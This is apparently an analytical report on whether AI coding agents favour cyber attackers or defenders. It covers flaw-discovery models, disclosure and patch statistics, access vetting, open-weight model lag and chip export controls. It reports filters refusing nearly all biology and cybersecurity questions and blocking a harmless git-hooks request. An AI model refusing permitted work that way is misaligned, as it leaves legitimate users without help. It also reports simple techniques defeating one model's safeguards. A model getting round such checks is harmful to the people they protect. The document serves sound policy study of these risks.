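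Investigators could replace some of these guesses with data by recording whether each attacker used an agent, which model it ran on, and how far the attack got before someone noticed. AISI could help with the rest by repeating its tests with active defenders, which it has said it plans to do. Measuring the share of failed steps that those defenders notice would be especially useful, because that share affects the chance of a successful attack as much as the agent's reliability does.

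## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A program's owner can use the same agent that an attacker would use, and once the owner finds and fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it. The agents' capability could therefore grow steeply while the number of successful attacks stays level or even falls. Whether this happens depends on how many flaws there are to find and how quickly people fix them.

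### A program with ten flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more into a conflict. In their model of hacking, a program has N flaws that someone could discover. Each side searches separately, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is

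S = A × (N − D) / N

where A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's, and neither counts beyond N. The table gives the results for a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
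| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort helps the attacker. Above five units of effort, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps along a border and a large enough one covers all of it. They treat better search tools as more effort, so in this model better agents help attackers first and defenders later. If the attacker always puts in twice as much effort as the defender, the peak number of usable flaws doubles to five, but the number still falls to zero once the defender has found all ten flaws.

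The model leaves out some things that matter for coding agents. Programmers keep adding flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers add them. Two sides with similar tools may also find the same flaws, which favours the defender, since an attacker who found the same five as the defender would have none left to exploit.

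In the model, a flaw is also closed as soon as the defender finds it. If defenders have closed only a share f of the flaws they have found, the formula becomes S = A × (N − f × D) / N. When f is 50% or less, the attacker's total keeps rising until both sides have found everything, so better agents never start to favour the defender. The attacker ends up with five usable flaws at f = 50% and one at 90%. Similar tools also help defenders less when f is low, because attackers will find the same flaws that defenders have listed but not yet fixed.

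### From discovery to an installed patch

Claude Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Anthropic reports that the model also built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and so run a fake bank website that looked genuine. wolfSSL's developers have since fixed it. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) describes how it handles such findings in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. A flaw has to go through six steps before users are safe:

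1. **Discovery.** The model reads the code and proposes a possible flaw. Agents have made this step quick and cheap.
2. **Checking.** One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report. An agent can supply a working exploit as evidence, but people make the judgement.
3. **Reporting.** The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, get the report privately. They normally have 90 days before anyone publishes the details.
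4. **Repair.** Maintainers decide whether the report is right, then write a fix and test it. Agents can draft the fix. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview were taking two weeks to patch on average.
5. **Release.** Maintainers add the fix to the versions people actually use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that exist in a project's main code but are missing from a released version.
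6. **Installation.** Companies, device makers and ordinary users install the update. For wolfSSL, each manufacturer that built the old version into a product has to send out its own.

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and the later steps depend on people too. Górny (2026), who packages software for Linux users, describes in *The next circle of security hell* having to judge whether each reported flaw matters and whether the proposed fix works without breaking something else. He worries that overloaded people who patch everything they can may be making things worse.

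Attackers have fewer steps to complete than defenders, and a public fix can help them by showing where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn such clues into working exploits. Developers then have less time between the first public hint of a flaw and the first attack.

Money spent on the slow steps may therefore do more good than money spent on finding more flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can pay for better discovery or faster response. When attacks are cheapest, the best plan puts all the extra money into response. Compared with spending on discovery alone, this cuts the expected time under compromise by 62% and the defender's total cost by 38%.

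### What Glasswing found and how much got fixed

Organisations that control their own code have repaired it fastest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that it fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Two Firefox versions earlier, it had fixed 22 found by Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to go through volunteers.

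The open-source results are much less encouraging. Most of the May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the current dashboard.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
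| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws over this period, and maintainers patched about 530 more. The number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some of these may be false alarms, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check. Others were only a few weeks old. However, the total of 629 patches includes every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not anyone has installed it.

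In October, Anthropic began letting open-source projects sign up to receive vulnerability reports straight from the model, without waiting for human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Projects that sign up hear about flaws sooner, but their maintainers have to check the reports themselves.

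The security researcher Patrick Garrity thinks the Glasswing programme is failing. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them after early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while maintainers have released fixes for 629. The larger number better measures how much has been repaired. Garrity also takes about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings.

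Garrity's evidence about wasted effort is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, they have accepted reports of low or medium severity only in public, because they were getting too many. Anthropic reports that 94% of reviewed findings were real, but that figure covers only about a sixth of the candidates and includes bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix.

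Even by Anthropic's count, open-source projects are far below the 50% that the adapted model requires. Mozilla is well above 50% for the flaws it has reported.

### Better exploits, but perhaps not better searches

Companies have found far more flaws since the spring, but this may be due as much to money as to better models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked separately at finding flaws and exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

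Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws that was hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious flaws published by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was subsidising its partners' searches at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

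Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which several AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier models were good at searching for flaws. The result is also the best evidence for the later stage that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which defenders have searched so thoroughly that a stronger tool finds little more.

Attackers seem to gain more directly from this jump, because they need an exploit, whereas defenders can fix a flaw without one. But a working exploit also helps defenders by proving that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages for defenders are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, which save reviewers' time. But by May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for only 62%.

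### Old devices and short keys

Many machines can't get a patch, or have owners who never install one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if organisations invest in defence. If D stays at zero in the ten-flaw program, the attacker can use every flaw it finds, so better agents help only the attacker. Large technology companies have started investing, but a small clinic may have nobody to do the work.

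Agents can also make an old device insecure even if its code has no mistakes. RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who works out the primes can read the messages or forge the signature. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, Claude helped to factor an 896-bit one.

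Breaking a 1,024-bit key takes much more computing power, but agents may also help organisations that have enough of it. Most websites stopped using keys of that length years ago, and the owner of a modern system can switch to a longer one. A device that accepts only updates signed with a fixed 1,024-bit key is much harder to protect, because an attacker who factors the key can sign a malicious update. Attackers have to factor each key separately, so the most valuable keys are at greatest risk.

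Owners of such devices can still make them harder to reach. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication, and detailed logs, because these help even when no patch arrives in time.

### Schneier's forecast and its critics

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (April 2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, as long as they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he expects this condition to fail for a while. Finding and exploiting flaws seems easier to him than finding and fixing them, and many systems will stay unpatched, so he predicts more danger in the short term. In the long run, he expects developers to use AI to find and fix flaws before they release software, which would give defenders the advantage.

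Garrity doubts the short-term danger. He has tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, about 0.5% of those published this year, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. This is somewhat reassuring about flaws that defenders have published, but it is weaker evidence about what attackers could do with the same model, because they would keep their discoveries secret and choose the flaws that suited them.

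A reader of Schneier's blog raised a different objection to the long-term forecast, arguing that nobody gets correct software by writing faulty code and then hunting for the faults, because every harder look finds more. By contrast, Mozilla says that the number of flaws is limited and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. It adds in a footnote that AI-written code might become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could then multiply faster than anyone can find them. Repeated scans of the same program would help settle this. If each stronger model finds fewer serious flaws in Firefox, as seems to have happened with curl, the long run in Schneier's forecast may be fairly close for well-maintained software.

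### Harms without a patch

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are together sufficient, but not strictly necessary, for their result. Two of them are that fully defending a route of attack makes it nearly useless, and that the defender can eventually cover every route. They suggest pathogens and phishing as cases for future work, but neither fits the software model well. An employee who recognises one fraudulent message may believe the next, and identifying a dangerous virus doesn't make anyone immune to it. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and then given to people one at a time.

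Better models may not close this gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model. If so, giving defenders the best model first would help less in biology than in software.

Screening DNA orders is closer to the software case, because the number of suppliers is limited and each one that screens properly closes a route for attackers. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Until such defences cover nearly all routes, sharing biological abilities widely is more dangerous than sharing the ability to find software flaws, even if both abilities improve at the same rate.

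### When discovery outpaces repair

A hypothetical program with 1,000 flaws illustrates how the speed of growth matters. Attackers and defenders each start by finding ten flaws a month, and that rate doubles every 12 months in one scenario and every four months in the other. Defenders fix flaws as they find them, up to a monthly limit.

| Discovery rate doubles every | Most fixes per month | Both sides have found every flaw after | Flaws still open then |
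|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 33 months | About 400 |
| 4 months | 20 | 17 months | About 690 |
| 12 months | 100 | 33 months | None |
| 4 months | 100 | 17 months | About 130 |

Defenders who fix 20 flaws a month finish after a little over four years at either growth rate. Faster discovery hardly helps them, because they already have a backlog of flaws to fix. It does help attackers, who know every remaining flaw for 34 months instead of 20. If defenders fix 100 flaws a month, attackers know every remaining flaw for only about six weeks under fast growth.

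If growth is slow, defenders with a modest capacity for repair can keep up for longer, and may keep up entirely if they expand it. If growth is fast, they need that capacity early, or better agents will favour attackers for years. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the useful question is how to shift the advantage towards defence, whichever side has it now. Agents that write and test reliable patches would do that, as would paid help for maintainers and automatic updates. Mozilla's results look like the rows with 100 fixes a month, while open-source projects, whose backlog tripled in under six months, look more like the rows with 20.

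## Whether access can be limited to trustworthy users, and for how long

A restriction gives slow defenders more time only if it keeps attackers from getting an equally good agent. To do that, providers have to identify a few attackers among many honest customers. This screening also loses most of its value once another developer publishes a similar model that anyone can download.

### What each check shows about intent

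In May, OpenAI wrote that to widen access responsibly, it needs to be more confident about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Providers rely on identity checks, vetting of organisations, request filters and account monitoring, but none of these answers all three questions.

An identity check confirms only who the user is, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company uses the data only for that. A confirmed name still gives investigators a person to look for and makes it harder for a banned customer to return. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects the checks to deter some hackers, but also expects that some frustrated customers will leave and that Anthropic will have to defend its privacy promises and the fairness of its appeals.

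Vetting an organisation shows what it has done before and what it could lose. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a company's own testing team has to name its leader, prove that the company has a security programme, and supply certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But it relies on the applicant to confirm that someone with authority over the target has approved each test. An honest firm can also have a dishonest employee or a stolen account, so applicants must attest to background checks and secure logins. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let a firm's own customers prompt the model, because it would know much less about those customers.

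A request filter classifies requests by subject, which is often the same for good and bad purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Because a filter can't detect motives, Anthropic sets it to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless.

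Account monitoring comes closest to showing intent because it covers behaviour over time. One request to test a login page is ambiguous, but an account that tests the login pages of 100 unrelated companies looks much more suspicious. By the time this pattern appears, the agent has already done some of the work. Monitoring also requires records. Anthropic generally requires members of its verification programme to let it keep their data, but some organisations have an exemption for internal work. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity and professional checks will not prevent all misuse.

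### Ten thousand flags for 95 attackers

Suppose an agent has 1 million users, 100 of whom are attackers. A filter catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest users. It flags 95 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged is an attacker. Honest users outnumber attackers so heavily that even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms.

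The provider could add a second check, such as human review. In this example, the reviewer catches 90% of attackers, wrongly rejects 5% of honest users, and makes mistakes independently of the filter. The provider can block only people who fail both checks, or give everyone both checks and block anyone who fails either.

| Who gets blocked | Attackers blocked | Attackers missed | Honest users blocked | Share of blocked users who are attackers |
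|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the filter flags | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Only people who fail both checks | 85 or 86 | 14 or 15 | About 500 | 15% |
| Anyone who fails either check | 99 or 100 | 0 or 1 | About 59,500 | 0.2% |

Blocking only people who fail both checks spares about 9,500 honest users but lets through nearly three times as many attackers as the filter alone. If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing everyone the filter flags also takes about 3,400 hours, or 1.7 work-years. If each honest user flagged waits two days for a decision, which is Anthropic's target for Defense Access, they lose about 20,000 days of access in total.

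Filters usually check individual requests, so a customer's risk of a false alarm grows with each one. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, a customer who makes 100 harmless requests has almost a 10% chance of being flagged at least once.

A flagged user is more likely to be a real threat in a group with more attackers. If one user in 100 meant harm instead of one in 10,000, about half of the users flagged by the same filter would be real threats. Providers can therefore do better by applying strict checks to the few customers who want working exploits than by applying them to everyone who writes code.

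Stopping 95% of attackers cuts the share of ill-intentioned users to a twentieth of what it was, so the formula for the largest safe user group allows 20 times as many people to have the agent. If the average harm per attempt doubled every year, that gain would last a little over four years. The gain from blocking only people who fail both checks would last less than three years.

### How many honest users get blocked

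Published figures on mistakes are incomplete. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) counts 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million in the second half. In July, Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

These totals are a poor measure of the number of attackers, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for signing up from a place it doesn't serve. By comparison, Guru and colleagues' study of malicious hacking covered 832 banned accounts over a year.

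In the first half of 2026, 398,000 users banned by Anthropic appealed, and 42,000 of them won. That is 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans, but many wrongly banned users may never have appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The true figure is probably lower, because wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal than users who broke the rules.

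How often a filter blocks harmless requests depends heavily on the subject. Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused in tests by the firm Vals AI. At that rate, a biology student could hardly have used the model for coursework.

Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because building better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests. Fable 5 can now explain lab results or symptoms, but it still passes professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

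Programmers get blocked too. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a request that the cyber filter blocked. Helton had asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic included biology, but not cybersecurity, among the categories where its false-alarm rates were lowest in September, so such mistakes are probably more common in security than in biology.

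None of these figures measures how many attackers the filters missed, which is the most important number for deciding how widely to sell an agent.

### How far behind the free models are

Even perfect vetting can't keep a capability from attackers who can download a model that has it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index to when a model with public weights matched it. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

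Open models used to take longer to catch up with closed ones. According to SemiAnalysis, they did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in early 2023, until July 2024. They then matched GPT-4o about seven months after its release.

Open-weight models are further behind closed models on hacking than on general tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places the best open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, where closed models were in the spring.

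| Estimate | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's estimates suggest that the gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and the middle of 2026. The July range comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which matched closed models four months older on short tasks and nearly seven months older on the simulated networks. The larger gap on the networks may mean that open-weight models have more trouble with long attacks, but AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Epoch AI's October estimate uses different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has since widened.

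AISI warned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By September, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come close, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Some scores are based on only a few tests.

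Anthropic's researchers think the capability their company had held back has arrived with GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach Mythos Preview's level within 6 to 12 months, but by its own account one did so in about three months.

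Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours tests before release, so outside evidence is useful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from patches that had not yet reached users.

The real lag could be somewhat longer than these estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private ones but only 4 to 6 on public ones, possibly because developers prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not. Raschka also measures the lag from a closed model's public release, although its developer may have had the capability for months by then. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated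 them.

For hacking, six months is a reasonable working estimate of how long access can be limited to trustworthy users. A hospital that needs a year to prepare would then be six months late. By the time it was ready, attackers would have agents with 1.8 times the time horizon it had prepared for if time horizons double every seven months, or 2.8 times if they double every four.

### Why other developers catch up

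Later developers learn from published methods and don't have to repeat the leaders' failed experiments. Anthropic gave this as its reason for removing details of its research progress from METR's assessment.

Developers can also train a model on a leading model's answers, which is easier than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. They need access to the leading model to do this, so a restricted release delays them. But copying Mythos Preview's answers is unlikely to be the main reason GLM-5.3 came close to it, because Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, though related models such as Fable 5 were on sale from June.

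Even if open-weight models had been six months behind the strongest model for years, theft of that model's weights could end the lag in a day, and past averages would not predict it.

As running costs fall, more people can use a capability once it is public. AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models always solved. A gang could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's.

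### The rule on remote access to chips

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and the United States is trying to limit the computing power they can use. These companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad without importing them. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau says its new rule should stop companies from using such rentals to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

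The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that work as a single linked system count together. Those already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

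Exporters also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The US government cited the risk that chips sent there would end up in China.

The rule does not stop anyone from publishing weights, and it formally removes the Biden administration's January 2025 control on some model weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk so far do not cover open models either. American policy therefore aims to make strong open-weight models slower to build but leaves developers free to release them.

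If the rule makes Chinese developers wait longer between major releases, the lag will lengthen even if each new model is as competitive as the last. For example, if each model is three months behind when it comes out and releases are six months apart, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release, averaging six. With a year between releases, it would grow to 15 months and average nine.

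If every Chinese company stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Amazon's open model Ergo would still be only about six months behind the best closed models on general tests. Chip controls on China can't lengthen that lag much while American companies publish strong models of their own. Lengthening it further would require something like the mandatory tests Amodei proposed, which would apply to both open and closed models.

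The US lead in computing power gives the controls some chance of working. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Even so, Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of the leaders.

Controls may also encourage the supply they are meant to limit. A Chinese developer that can't rent Nvidia chips has to buy from domestic makers, and its orders help them pay for better chips and software. It also has more reason to find methods that need less computing power, and others can then copy those methods. Once China has enough chips of its own, American licences will no longer slow its developers. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's focus on the most advanced models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

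Losing access to a data centre slows a developer within months, whereas building chip factories takes years. The November rule might therefore lengthen the lag in the late 2020s and shorten it in the 2030s. The size of each effect depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers improve, which is uncertain.

### Planning ten years ahead with a short or a long lag

The longer the lag, the later attackers would get an agent that can do a year of skilled work. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026 and assumes steady growth.

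| Doubling time | Leading agents reach a 2,000-hour task | Free agents, six-month lag | Free agents, three-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Early 2029 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| 7 months | Early 2031 | Mid-2031 | Early 2034 |
| 12 months | Late 2033 | Mid-2034 | Late 2036 |

With a six-month lag, attackers would have such an agent well before 2036 in every row, however carefully the leading companies vetted their customers. A restriction could only delay attackers' access to each new capability. Governments would need to give defenders early access to each new generation of models and help them install what they need before the free version arrives, repeating this work about 20 times in ten years.

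Providers would also have reason to loosen checks on older models. When a free model can do the same things, the 95 attackers a filter catches can switch to it, while the filter still blocks the 9,999 honest users. The filter then prevents much less harm but causes nearly as much inconvenience, so strict checks are most useful on the newest models.

If the lag grew to three years, vetting would matter far more. At a 12-month doubling time, agents capable of a year's work would be limited to approved users for nearly all of the remaining decade. Hospitals with slow procurement could prepare in time. But anyone a provider wrongly rejected would be shut out for years instead of months, which would strengthen the objection that restriction concentrates power. A fair appeal to someone outside the company would become much more important.

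A long lag is also more likely to end suddenly. If there were a 10% chance each year that someone would steal or leak the leading weights, the chance would be about 5% over a six-month lag and 27% over a three-year one. A longer lag would also make the weights more valuable to a thief, because nobody could download anything close to them. Hospitals and power companies would therefore be unwise to leave their repairs until the third year of a three-year lag.
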